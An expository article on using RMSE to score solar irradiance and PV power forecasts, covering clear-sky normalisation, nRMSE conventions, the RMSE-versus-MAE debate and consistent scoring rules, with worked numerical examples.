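# RMSE as the main score for forecasts of solar irradiance and other bounded quantities

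## Solar irradiance, its limits and the basic error scores

Solar forecasting means predicting how much sunlight will reach the ground, or how much electricity solar panels will make from it, some minutes to some days ahead. Forecasters usually score these predictions by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecasts and observations. Weather forecasters score temperature and air pressure the same way, and many machine-learning models train on the same quantity without the root. RMSE is awkward for sunlight because sunlight cannot fall below zero, the height of the sun sets a rough ceiling on it, and in cloudy climates it is more often close to that ceiling or far below it than halfway between. Wind power, humidity and cloud cover also have limits, so scoring them raises the same questions.

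*What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (2021) reviews 180 papers on photovoltaic (PV) power, the output of solar panels, and lists at least 18 error measures. RMSE is among the three most popular, alongside the mean absolute error (MAE) and a percentage version of MAE.

### What forecasters predict, and for whom

The standard quantity is global horizontal irradiance (GHI), the solar power reaching a level surface, in watts per square metre. It counts the direct beam of the sun together with the diffuse light from the rest of the sky. Plant owners and grid operators care more about PV power, which follows irradiance almost in proportion. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, write the output of a plant under a cloudless sky as

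$$P_{cs} = PR \cdot C \cdot \frac{G_{cs}}{1000\ \text{W/m}^2}$$

where $G_{cs}$ is the cloudless GHI, $C$ is the installed capacity (the output the panels would give at 1,000 W/m² in a standard test) and $PR$ is a performance ratio that lumps together the losses in panels, wiring and inverter. Their test plant in Porto has a capacity of 16.32 kW and a performance ratio of 0.854, so a cloudless 800 W/m² would give about 11.1 kW. The proportion is only approximate, since panels usually tilt and lose efficiency as they heat up.

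Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so there is a cost when a solar farm misses its stated output. In the UK, generators can revise their stated output until an hour before the period it covers (Cargan, Landa-Silva and Triguero, 2023, *Local-Global Methods for Generalised Solar Irradiance Forecasting*). After that, the grid operator has to make up any difference and often passes the cost on to the producer that caused it. Traders who bid in the day-ahead market need forecasts 24 to 48 hours ahead, while a battery controller may need a forecast for only the next few minutes.

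Which information is useful depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Sky cameras show individual clouds approaching the plant, which helps with forecasts minutes ahead. Weather satellites photograph whole cloud fields every 5 to 15 minutes, and extrapolating the clouds' motion is useful up to a few hours ahead. Beyond roughly six hours, according to Khan and colleagues, most of the skill comes from numerical weather prediction, which solves the physical equations of the atmosphere but on too coarse a grid to resolve single clouds.

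Forecast errors grow quickly even within the range of the cameras. Nie, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on sky images and recent measurements for *SolarBench*, a benchmark with 11 sites on five continents. The network's median RMSE across sites rose from 86 W/m² at 10 minutes ahead to 133 W/m² at two hours.

Some published forecasts have a lead time of zero. Khan and colleagues point out that many studies estimate PV output from weather measured in the same hour. This is useful for filling gaps in a record, and the scores can be very good because measured irradiance alone explains most of the variation in output. But these estimates can't be used to plan the next day, and their RMSE should not be compared with that of a day-ahead forecast.

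### Clear-sky irradiance and the clear-sky index

Much of the variation in GHI is plain astronomy. The sun rises, climbs and sets, higher in June than in December in the northern hemisphere, and any almanac can supply that part of the forecast. To isolate the part that clouds control, forecasters compute the clear-sky irradiance, which is the irradiance a model gives for the same place and time without clouds, and divide the measurement by it:

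$$k = \frac{G}{G_{cs}}$$

The clear-sky index is the ratio of actual irradiance to the irradiance a cloudless sky would give, so a value of 0.3 means that 30% of the clear-sky light gets through. Smart persistence, the usual reference forecast, keeps the index at its current value and lets only the sun's position change.

The denominator of the clear-sky index comes from a model. Lohmann, Monahan and Heinemann (2016), in *Local short-term variability in solar irradiance*, stress that there is no single clear-sky index for a given measurement, because models differ in their assumptions about haze and water vapour. The problem is worst near sunrise and sunset, when the index is a ratio of two small numbers, so Lohmann and colleagues discard all data with the sun below 15°. Nie and colleagues instead handle outliers by forcing every index into the range 0.05 to 1.5.

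### A hard floor and a soft ceiling

GHI cannot be negative, and in daylight it almost never reaches zero because even the darkest clouds let some light through. It has no such fixed upper limit. GHI can briefly exceed the clear-sky value, which is the irradiance under a cloudless sky, when the sun shines through a gap in the clouds and the surrounding clouds send extra light to the same spot. Lohmann and colleagues report excesses of more than 50% over the clear-sky value on short timescales.

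They attributed the excess mainly to light reflecting off the sides of clouds. *Mechanisms of surface solar irradiance variability under broken clouds* (Mol and van Heerwaarden, 2025) gives a more detailed and rather different account, based on simulations that trace light through cloud fields modelled on real observations. Droplets in thin clouds deflect most light by less than 5°, so it lands just beside the path of the direct beam. This effect alone can raise irradiance under fields of altocumulus, which are small mid-level clouds, more than 50% above the clear-sky value. Thick flat clouds instead send diffuse light downwards, creating bright patches directly beneath them. Tall clouds brighten the ground on their sunlit side, but the light scatters many times inside the cloud before it escapes, rather than simply reflecting off its side. Snow increases the excess by reflecting light back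 up to the cloud base, which scatters some of it down again.

*Surface solar extremes in the most irradiated region on earth, Altiplano* (Cordero, Feron and colleagues, 2023) reports the most extreme case, a burst of 2,177 W/m² on Chile's Chajnantor Plateau, 5,148 metres above sea level. Irradiance at the top of the atmosphere is only about 1,361 W/m², so neither that value nor the clear-sky value is a strict maximum for forecasts.

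This matters less over longer averaging times, because the bursts last seconds to minutes and mostly cancel against the shadows over an hour. PV power has a firmer upper limit than irradiance because an inverter caps output at its rating.

### Two peaks

Irradiance values are not spread evenly between their floor and ceiling. In *Cloud cover effect of clear-sky index distributions*, Smith, Bright and Crook (2017) computed the clear-sky index for 1,121,334 hourly measurements taken at 63 UK weather stations from 2010 to 2013. The histogram has one peak near 1, from hours with little or no cloud, and another near 0.3, from mostly cloudy hours, with fewer values in between.

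The shape of the distribution changes with the height of the sun. Below 10° there is only one peak, around 0.3 to 0.4. Most of the implausibly high values above 1.2 also occur at these angles. The clear-sky peak starts to appear between 10° and 20°. As the sun climbs further, that peak grows taller and narrower while the cloudy one flattens into a broad hump, and above 50° the index barely exceeds 1.1. Most single stations show both peaks, but some in Scotland and Northern Ireland have almost no clear-sky peak.

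Knowing the cloud cover would not narrow down the index much. Smith and colleagues cite measurements under fully overcast skies in which the index ranged from 0.07 beneath thick rain cloud to 1.00 beneath thin cirrus.

The distribution also has two peaks at much finer time resolution. Under small fair-weather cumulus, Mol and van Heerwaarden describe shadows 50% to 80% darker than a clear sky and sunlit patches brighter than a clear sky, with fast changes between the two. The hourly average under such a sky can be an intermediate value that hardly occurred during the hour.

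### Bias, MAE, MSE and RMSE

A point forecast gives a single number for each time. Write $f_i$ for the forecast, $y_i$ for the observation and $n$ for the number of pairs. The four basic scores are

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i) \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f_i - y_i|$$

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

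Bias shows whether the forecasts run high or low on average, but positive and negative errors cancel out. MAE is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. MSE, the mean squared error, is in squared units, and RMSE is its square root, which is in watts per square metre.

Suppose four hourly forecasts miss by +50, −50, +50 and −250 W/m². The bias is −50 W/m², the MAE is 100 W/m² and the RMSE is about 132 W/m². The main practical difference between MAE and RMSE is that RMSE gives large misses more weight. Here the largest miss accounts for 62.5% of the total absolute error but 89% of the total squared error. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size.

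MSE is also exactly the sum of the squared bias and the variance of the errors, which are 2,500 and 15,000 in the example. Someone who knew that these forecasts ran 50 W/m² low on average could add 50 to each and lower the RMSE to about 122 W/m² without predicting clouds any better.

Pyranometers have measurement errors, so a forecast can be penalized for disagreeing with a slightly wrong observation. The Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Metrics*, the documentation of an evaluation platform for solar forecasts, describes a tolerance that users can set as a percentage of the observation. Any error within the tolerance counts as zero, so changing this setting alone can change the RMSE computed from the same data.

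### Forecasts that give probabilities

A predictive distribution gives probabilities for all possible values instead of one number. Forecasters often report it as a few quantiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, or as an interval that should contain the observation 80% of the time. Khan and colleagues note that grid operators increasingly ask for such forecasts because they size their reserves from the range of plausible outcomes.

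To grade a whole distribution, forecasters commonly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F_i(x)$ be the forecast probability that the value will be $x$ or less. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \left(F_i(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y_i\}\right)^2 dx$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y_i\}$ is 0 below the observed value and 1 from there upwards. The integral measures how far the forecast curve departs from the step that the observation draws, and lower is better. The result has the units of the forecast quantity. For a point forecast, $F_i$ is itself a step, at $f_i$. The two steps differ by exactly 1 between $f_i$ and $y_i$ and agree everywhere else, so the integral is $|f_i - y_i|$ and the CRPS equals the MAE. That makes it possible to compare a point forecast and a distribution on one scale.

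If irradiance in a given hour is equally likely to be 300 W/m² under cloud or 900 W/m² in sunshine, a forecast that gives each value a 50% probability has a CRPS of 0.25 × 600 = 150 W/m², whichever occurs. A point forecast of 600 W/m² scores 300 W/m² in both cases, and a point forecast of 900 W/m² scores 0 or 600 W/m², which averages 300 W/m².

CRPS penalises intervals that are too narrow and miss too many observations, as well as those that are needlessly wide. In the Porto test, the 80% interval from Khan and colleagues' raw model contained only 64.5% of the observations. They widened it by a margin learned from earlier data, which raised the coverage to 81.7% and the average width from 3.45 to 4.07 kW.

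### Normalised RMSE and its divisors

An RMSE of 2 kW is very large for a rooftop system and negligible for a large solar farm. To compare plants, researchers divide RMSE by a typical size of the quantity to get normalised RMSE (nRMSE), usually expressed as a percentage, but they do not agree on the divisor. The PV review gives separate formulas for dividing by the mean output and by the installed or peak capacity, and a third for studies that rescale their data before computing any error. Nie and colleagues divide by the root mean square of the observations, so that the divisor reflects variability as well as the average level. The Solar Forecast Arbiter divides power errors by the plant's capacity and does not normalise irradiance errors.

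The choice changes the percentage greatly. Khan and colleagues' best model for Porto had an nRMSE of 11.61% of capacity over daytime hours, which is an RMSE of 1.89 kW. It explained 78.6% of the variance in output ($R^2$ = 0.786), which implies that the output had a standard deviation of about 4.1 kW. If the mean daytime output is 5 kW, a round figure chosen for illustration, the root mean square of the output is $\sqrt{5^2 + 4.1^2}$, or about 6.46 kW. The last column also assumes that night takes up half of all hours and that the forecast correctly gives zero for those hours.

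| Divisor | Daytime value | nRMSE, daytime only | nRMSE, all 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 16.32 kW | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Root mean square of output | 6.46 kW | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Mean output | 5.00 kW | 37.9% | 53.6% |

Every percentage in the table describes the same forecast. Including the nights doubles the number of hours without changing the sum of squared errors, so the RMSE falls by a factor of √2. *Reporting of Irradiance Model Relative Errors*, a conference paper on these conventions, makes the same point about total and average error. Capacity does not change at night, so the RMSE as a percentage of capacity falls. The mean output halves, so the RMSE as a percentage of the mean rises. The root mean square of the output falls by the same factor as the RMSE, so that percentage does not change.

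Rescaling the data can also make the RMSE misleading. If a researcher maps output from zero to capacity onto the range 0 to 1, the RMSE of the rescaled numbers equals the RMSE as a percentage of capacity, here 11.6%. Mapping it onto −1 to 1, which is also common, doubles the figure to 23.2%.

Fixed grades for nRMSE are therefore risky. *Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan* (2025), a study of a Nigerian site, rates an nRMSE below 10% as excellent, 10% to 20% as good, 20% to 30% as fair and anything higher as poor. The study divides by the mean, which would make the Porto forecast poor. Under the same bands, the other figures in the table could make it fair, good or excellent.

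Khan and colleagues prefer to divide by capacity because it does not vary with the season, whereas a low winter mean makes ordinary errors look large. However, dividing by capacity makes errors look small for a plant in a dim climate, whose output seldom comes near capacity. Dividing each error by its own observation, as the mean absolute percentage error does, is the worst option for sunlight, because the observation approaches zero at dawn and dusk and the ratio becomes very large.

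Studies differ in how they treat hours of low sun. Khan and colleagues keep every hour with the sun above the horizon, while Lohmann and colleagues' 15° cutoff would remove the early morning and late afternoon and, at high latitudes, much of the winter. Outputs and errors are small when the sun is low, so including these hours affects the score in the same way as including nights, but less strongly.

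The score also depends on the test period. Another Porto model, whose error over the full year was close to the best model's, had a monthly nRMSE that ranged from 9.1% of capacity in June 2016 to 13.0% in May 2016. The PV review found some evidence that researchers pick favourable days to report, and it recommends test periods of at least a year.

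## Why RMSE became the standard score

### Counts of published practice

Squared error is the most common score in forecasting research, especially in meteorology. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve leading journals and identified every paper with a table or figure that summarised forecasts by an average score. The table below gives the totals for each field. Many papers used several scores. The squared-error column includes RMSE, since taking the root does not change which forecast scores best.

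| Field | Papers that score forecasts | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorology | 109 | 98 | 19 | 2 |
| Forecasting | 57 | 44 | 23 | 13 |
| Statistics | 28 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| Econometrics | 14 | 13 | 2 | 1 |

Gneiting also collected four surveys of businesses and other organisations, published between 1982 and 2007. In the oldest, 27% of respondents used squared error and 9% used absolute percentage error. In the three later surveys, only 6% to 10% used squared error and 44% to 52% used percentage error. Gneiting presumes that businesses prefer percentage error because they mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which are never negative. Sunlight is never negative either, but solar forecasters may have avoided percentage error because it causes problems at dawn and dusk. They also depend on weather models and probably adopted some habits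 from the people who run them.

### The rules of weather centres

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, requires forecasting centres to submit a standard set of scores every month, including RMSE. In its manual for these centres, WMO (2023) makes RMSE compulsory for temperature and wind in the upper air but only recommends MAE. For temperature and wind near the ground, centres must compute bias, MAE and RMSE.

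For rain, centres count how often the forecast and the observation each exceeded 1, 10 and 50 mm in a day, and they do not compute RMSE. Irradiance is not on the list of quantities, but cloud cover is, and centres that score it compute both RMSE and counts.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) coordinates the exchange, which is meant to help centres compare and improve their forecasts. They can only make these comparisons if everyone uses the same score. Haiden (2026), for example, used the shared scores to compare centres' winter forecasts of temperature and wind by RMSE and bias. The German weather service was generally ahead, with ECMWF in the middle.

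Under its strategy for 2016 to 2025, ECMWF defined two primary and six supplementary headline scores to track its progress, and none of them is an RMSE. One primary score is the number of days ahead at which the anomaly correlation for the pressure pattern about 5 km up drops to 80%. The anomaly correlation compares forecast and actual departures from the normal value for the date. The other primary score uses CRPS to grade probability forecasts of temperature.

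In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) call RMSE a "complementary measure". The yearly average RMSE of the six-day forecast had just reached its lowest value in both hemispheres, while the anomaly correlation showed no clear improvement. But Haiden and colleagues think the southern figure probably benefited from weather that changed less from day to day than usual, which made it easier to predict.

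### The 2020 recommendation for solar forecasts

Solar forecasters had no such rulebook, and 33 researchers tried to write one in *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* (Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues, 2020). They found that verification of point forecasts was "still far from being standardized" and recommended that researchers examine the joint distribution of forecasts and observations. They also wanted every study to report an RMSE skill score, the fraction by which a forecast reduces the RMSE of a reference forecast, in this case a blend of persistence and climatology.

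The same RMSE can be good in a changeable climate and poor in a desert, so raw RMSEs from different places can't show which model is better. If everyone measures improvement over the same kind of reference forecast, results from different sites and years become roughly comparable. This is a good argument for agreeing on one score, but it applies equally to an MAE skill score, so it doesn't justify squaring the errors.

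Yang, who led the 2020 review, later co-wrote a criticism of it. In *Potential root mean square error skill score*, Mayer and Yang (2024) note that the RMSE skill score has become the most widely used skill score in solar forecasting, and argue that requiring it everywhere is unfair to some forecasts. The mean of the predictive distribution minimizes expected squared error, while the median minimizes expected absolute error, so a team that tunes its model for MAE will score worse on RMSE than it could.

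One example uses 32,400 versions of a physical model that turns weather forecasts into day-ahead PV output. No version had both the lowest RMSE and the lowest MAE. The version with the lowest RMSE had an RMSE skill score of 36.1%, the version with the lowest MAE had 33.7%, and the worst version had 27.3%. Choosing the version with the lowest MAE therefore lowered the RMSE skill score by more than a quarter of the gap between the best and worst versions.

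### The argument from Gaussian errors

The classic mathematical reason for squaring the errors depends on the Gaussian distribution, also known as the normal distribution or bell curve. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, sets out the argument for earth scientists. Assume that the errors are independent and all follow the same distribution. The likelihood $L$ is the probability density that a model assigns to the observations that actually occurred, and, other things being equal, the data favour the model with the higher likelihood. Independence makes $L$ a product with one factor per observation, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and for Laplace errors with scale $b$, the result is

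$$-\log L_{\text{Gauss}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i)^2 + n\log\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right), \qquad -\log L_{\text{Laplace}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f_i-y_i| + n\log(2b)$$

The forecasts $f_i$ appear only in the sums, so the most likely model is the one with the lowest MSE if the errors are Gaussian and the lowest MAE if they are Laplace.

The Gaussian and Laplace distributions differ mainly in how often they allow large errors. If errors have a standard deviation of 100 W/m², the chance of a miss larger than 400 W/m² is about one in 16,000 under a Gaussian distribution and one in 290 under a Laplace distribution. Squared error penalizes a miss of that size so heavily because, under the Gaussian assumption, a good model would almost never make one.

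Solar errors don't fit either distribution well. Their distribution changes with the weather, with small errors in settled sunshine and large ones under broken cloud. In the earlier example of an hour equally likely to bring 300 or 900 W/m², a forecast of 600 W/m² is wrong by 300 W/m² either way, so the error can only be +300 or −300 W/m².

When errors aren't Gaussian, Hodson recommends transforming the data until they look Gaussian, or else using a likelihood that fits them. River flow, for example, is often close to Gaussian on a logarithmic scale. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, and on that scale the gap between 0.001 and 1 is as large as the gap between 1 and 1,000. For rivers that sometimes run dry, modellers therefore combine a separate probability of zero flow with a distribution for the positive values. Solar forecasters who use RMSE on raw irradiance neither transform the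 data nor fit a likelihood to the errors, so they can't use the Gaussian argument to justify RMSE.

### Convenience

Squared error is easy to minimize. Its slope, $2(f_i - y_i)$, passes smoothly through zero, so the best linear model is the solution to a set of linear equations. Absolute error has a corner at zero, so finding the best model takes a search. That was a serious obstacle when people calculated by hand. It matters much less for a neural network, because training one takes a long search under either loss.

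Squared error also splits into parts that suggest different remedies. MSE is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, and the variance splits again. Let $s_f$ and $s_y$ be the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations, and $r$ the correlation between them. Then

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + (s_f - r\,s_y)^2 + (1-r^2)\,s_y^2$$

Suppose the forecasts and observations both have a standard deviation of 250 W/m², their correlation is 0.8 and the bias is 30 W/m². The three parts of the mean squared error are then 900, 2,500 and 22,500, and the RMSE is 161 W/m². Subtracting the bias removes the first part, and shrinking the forecasts' swings around their average by a fifth removes the second. The third part, which alone gives an RMSE of 150 W/m², goes down only if the forecasts follow the weather more closely. ECMWF's *Verification methodology* uses a similar split of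 a squared-error skill score into correlation, miscalibration and bias. MAE has no equally simple split, which gives RMSE an advantage for diagnosing a model.

RMSE has the same units as irradiance, but this is a weaker reason for its adoption, since MAE is in W/m² too. The square root also causes a small problem, because RMSEs from different periods cannot simply be averaged. Two months of equal length with RMSEs of 50 and 150 W/m² have a combined RMSE of 112 W/m², not 100. WMO therefore tells centres to average the squared errors when they combine periods.

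### Large errors

Solar researchers also choose RMSE because it gives extra weight to large errors. Abdullah and Mohammed (2026), in *Outperforming Self-Attention Mechanisms in Solar Irradiance Forecasting via Physics-Guided Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict irradiance in Omdurman, Sudan, one hour ahead. They call RMSE their "primary criterion" because this sensitivity helps them judge whether the model avoids drastic failures that could destabilise a PV system. They also used RMSE to train the network and choose its settings, so they at least avoided the mismatch that Mayer and Yang describe.

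The extra weight on large errors can reverse a ranking. Consider two forecasts for the same ten hours:

| Errors over ten hours | MAE (W/m²) | RMSE (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of 20 W/m² and one of 400 W/m² | 58 | 128 |
| Ten of 100 W/m² | 100 | 100 |

The uneven forecast wins on MAE and loses on RMSE, and this would hold if its one big miss were anywhere between about 311 W/m² and 820 W/m². With a smaller miss it would win on both scores, and with a larger one it would lose on both.

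The exact relation between the two scores appears in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a conference abstract on ocean forecasts:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(|f_i - y_i|)$$

The square of the RMSE equals the square of the MAE plus the variance of the error sizes. This follows from the usual formula for a variance (the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean). For the uneven forecast, the two terms are 3,364 and 12,996, which add up to 16,360 and give an RMSE of 127.9. For the steady forecast, the variance is zero. When two forecasts have the same MAE, the one whose errors are more even in size therefore has the lower RMSE.

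RMSE only partly measures what a grid operator wants to know. Abdullah and Mohammed's model had an RMSE of 19.53 W/m². A model that missed by 19.53 W/m² every hour would have that score, and so would a model that was perfect except for a miss of 400 W/m² about once every 420 hours. An operator can't tell from RMSE alone which of these to expect. RMSE also treats a surplus of sunshine and a shortfall alike, and power grids give no particular reason to square the errors rather than raise them to the fourth power, which would penalize large misses even more. Someone worried about large misses can count them. ECMWF does this for temperature, and one of its supplementary headline scores is the share of five-day forecasts with a CRPS above 5 °C.

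### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE) over the root mean square*, started the modern argument by calling RMSE an "inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error". They object that RMSE depends on more than the average size of the errors, so readers are mistaken to take it for the typical miss. In the ten-hour example, the RMSE is 128 W/m², but nine of the ten misses were only 20 W/m². The number of errors, $n$, also matters, because for a given MAE the RMSE can lie anywhere between the MAE and $\sqrt{n}$ times the MAE. With ten hours and an MAE of 58 W/m², the range is 58 to 183 W/m².

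A later article in Eos, from the same side of the dispute, went further, arguing that measures based on squares "erratically overestimate" average error and that most models are therefore more accurate than their published scores suggest. "Erratically" is fair, since the gap between RMSE and MAE varies with the spread of the errors, but "overestimate" assumes that MAE is the true average error, which is the point in dispute.

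Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argued that RMSE is the better score when errors are Gaussian, and that researchers were wrong to drop it in favour of MAE alone. They also showed that RMSE satisfies the triangle inequality, a requirement for any measure of distance, which means that the direct route from A to C can't be longer than the route through B. MSE doesn't satisfy it. For forecasts of 0, 1 and 2, the MSE between the first and the last is 4, while the two steps between them add up to only 2. RMSE gives 2 both ways. MAE also satisfies the inequality, so this argument answers an objection to RMSE but doesn't show that it is better than MAE.

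Chai and Draxler recommended reporting several scores, including both RMSE and mean absolute error (MAE), and did not claim that RMSE is superior in general. In an *Interactive comment* (2014) on their draft, an anonymous referee was surprised that the topic was open to debate at all.

Hodson agrees with the referee. Statisticians have long known that the right score depends on the distribution of the errors, and people have argued about squared and absolute errors since the 18th century. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that squared error is best for Gaussian errors. But he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote to the paper saying that absolute error often did better in practice, because real observations usually include a few outliers.

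The two sides also disagree about those outliers. Willmott and his co-authors see MAE's lower sensitivity to them as an advantage, while Chai and Draxler suggest throwing them out. Hodson thinks neither solution is ideal, since both work for small departures from a Gaussian but get worse as the departure grows. Throwing outliers out seems especially unwise for solar forecasts, because many of the largest errors come from clouds that the forecast got wrong, and these are the errors operators most need to know about.

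Hodson also objects to reporting both scores by default, because they are not independent and readers have no rule for weighing one against the other. Hodson would weigh them by their likelihoods and report only one if the errors clearly fit one distribution better. This is sensible for choosing between models but seems too strict for describing a single model. A reader who knows that a forecast has an MAE of 58 W/m² and an RMSE of 128 W/m² can work out that it was off by 282 W/m² or more at least once, because the largest error is at least MSE divided by MAE. The reader could not work this out from either score alone. Mayer and Yang would allow both scores to give this kind of information, as long as the forecast is ultimately judged by the score the forecaster was trying to minimize.

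## What squared error rewards in theory

Most solar forecasts give a single number, even when the forecaster is unsure about the weather. The best number to give depends on the score. It is the mean of the predictive distribution for squared error and the median for absolute error. When there are clouds, the mean and median can differ by more than 100 W/m².

### The mean and the median

Let $Y$ be the irradiance that will occur, $\mu$ the mean of the forecaster's predictive distribution and $f$ the forecast. Write $Y = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the unpredictable part and averages zero. The expected squared error, which is the average over all possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, is

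$$E[(f-Y)^2] = (f-\mu)^2 - 2(f-\mu)\,E[\varepsilon] + E[\varepsilon^2] = (f-\mu)^2 + \text{Var}(Y)$$

The middle term vanishes because $E[\varepsilon]=0$. The forecast appears only in $(f-\mu)^2$, so the best choice is $f=\mu$. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves the same identity for a model's average over many cases, where the MSE is the model's mean squared distance from the best forecast its inputs allow, plus a remainder that no model with those inputs can remove.

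For absolute error, imagine raising the forecast slightly. The error grows for every outcome below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it, so

$$\frac{d}{df}\,E|f-Y| = P(Y<f) - P(Y>f)$$

Raising the forecast reduces the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best forecast is the median. Only the amount of probability on each side matters, not how far away the outcomes are. If the forecaster learns that a possible cloud is darker than expected, the mean falls but the median doesn't change, provided the cloudy outcomes were already below it.

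The mean and the median coincide when the distribution is symmetric and differ when it is skewed, though never by more than one standard deviation. Hours that will probably be clear have a long tail of cloudy outcomes, which pulls the mean below the median. Hours that will probably be overcast have the opposite skew.

The median is not always a sensible forecast either. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, considers products that sell an average of 0.05, 0.3 or 0.6 units per period. For all three, the most likely sale and the median are both zero. A forecast of zero in every period therefore has the lowest expected MAE, but it does not help anyone decide how much to stock.

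### One hour with two outcomes

Suppose the clear-sky irradiance for an hour is 800 W/m², with a 70% chance that the sky stays clear (a clear-sky index of 1.0) and a 30% chance of cloud (an index of 0.3). The irradiance will be either 800 or 240 W/m². The mean is 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 240 = 632 W/m², and the median is 800 W/m².

The table gives the scores that three forecasts would get over many such hours. The last column is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

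| Forecast (W/m²) | Bias (W/m²) | RMSE (W/m²) | MAE (W/m²) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | −392 | 469 | 392 | 49% |
| 632 (mean) | 0 | 257 | 235 | 64% |
| 800 (median) | +168 | 307 | 168 | 70% |

The mean, 632 W/m², has the lowest RMSE even though that irradiance never occurs. The median has the lowest MAE but is 168 W/m² too high on average. The forecast of 240 W/m² has the lowest MAPE even though cloud is the less likely outcome. Gneiting explains that the best forecast under percentage error is the median after dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome itself. Here 0.3/240 is larger than 0.7/800, so the reweighted median is the cloudy value.

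A forecaster who expects thin, even cloud and exactly 632 W/m² would give the same number as one who expects either bright sun or deep shade. RMSE scores the two forecasts the same, because a single number contains no information about the spread. A forecast that gives both outcomes their correct probabilities again scores better than any single number, with an expected CRPS of 0.7 × 0.3 × 560 = 118 W/m².

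Means do have the practical advantage that they add up. Suppose two distant solar plants each face this hour independently, and each produces 8 MW in sunshine and 2.4 MW under cloud. The median for each plant is 8 MW, so the two medians add up to 16 MW. But the chance that both plants are in sunshine is only 49%, and the median of their total output is 10.4 MW. The means add up exactly, at 6.32 MW per plant and 12.64 MW for the pair. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) makes this argument for sales forecasts, which often have to add up across shops and regions, and concludes that squared error is the only common measure whose best forecasts always add up. For a grid operator who sums the forecasts of hundreds of plants, this is a better reason to use RMSE than the Gaussian argument.

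### Consistent scores

Gneiting generalises these results with the idea of a consistent score, a term that goes back to the meteorologists Murphy and Daan in 1985. Let $t$ be the summary that someone has asked for, such as the mean. A score $S$ is consistent for that summary if

$$E[S(t,Y)] \le E[S(f,Y)]$$

for every predictive distribution and every other forecast $f$. In words, a forecaster can't expect a better score by reporting anything other than the requested summary. The score is strictly consistent if every other forecast does worse. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, provided the variance is finite, and absolute error is consistent for the median. RMSE, like MSE, selects the mean.

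Squared error is not the only score that is consistent for the mean. Subject to some technical conditions, all of them have the form

$$S(f,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(f) - \phi'(f)(y-f)$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards. Choosing $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives squared error. Choosing $\phi(y)=-\log y$ gives $y/f - \log(y/f) - 1$, which depends only on the ratio of observation to forecast. Under this score, forecasting 100 W/m² when 50 occurs costs as much as forecasting 800 when 400 occurs. The best forecast in the two-outcome hour is still 632 W/m². Squared error is the only member of the family, apart from multiples of it, that depends only on the difference between forecast and observation. Wanting the mean is therefore not a sufficient reason to choose RMSE. The choice matters because real forecasts are imperfect, and two scores that are consistent for the same summary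 can rank them differently.

Weighting the errors can also unintentionally change the best forecast. If a researcher multiplies each squared error by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the observation, Gneiting shows that the best forecast becomes $E[Y\,w(Y)]/E[w(Y)]$. If a solar forecaster who cares most about clouds counts every cloudy hour twice, the best forecast in the two-outcome hour drops from 632 to 542 W/m², which is too low on average. If the forecaster scores only the hours that turned out cloudy, it drops to 240 W/m². Weights that depend only on what the forecaster knew in advance, such as the height of the sun, don't have this effect.

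Some summaries have no consistent score, meaning no score that reliably favours a forecaster who reports them honestly. One is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. A grid planner could reasonably ask for this number, and risk managers in finance use a similar one.

From this definition, Gneiting derives a practical rule that anyone asking for a point forecast should either announce the score in advance or ask for a particular summary, such as the mean, and use a score that is consistent for it. Asking for "a forecast" and choosing the scores afterwards can lead to absurd results, as one of Gneiting's simulations shows. Three forecasters predict a volatile quantity that averages 1 and is strongly skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. An expert who knows how the data arise always reports the true mean, while the other two always say 5 and 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the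 expert has the lowest MSE, 5.07 against 7.61 for the forecaster who always says 0.05. But the forecaster who always says 0.05 has a slightly lower MAE than the expert, 0.96 against 0.97. If the expert had known that the score was MAE and reported the median, the expert's MAE would have been 0.86.

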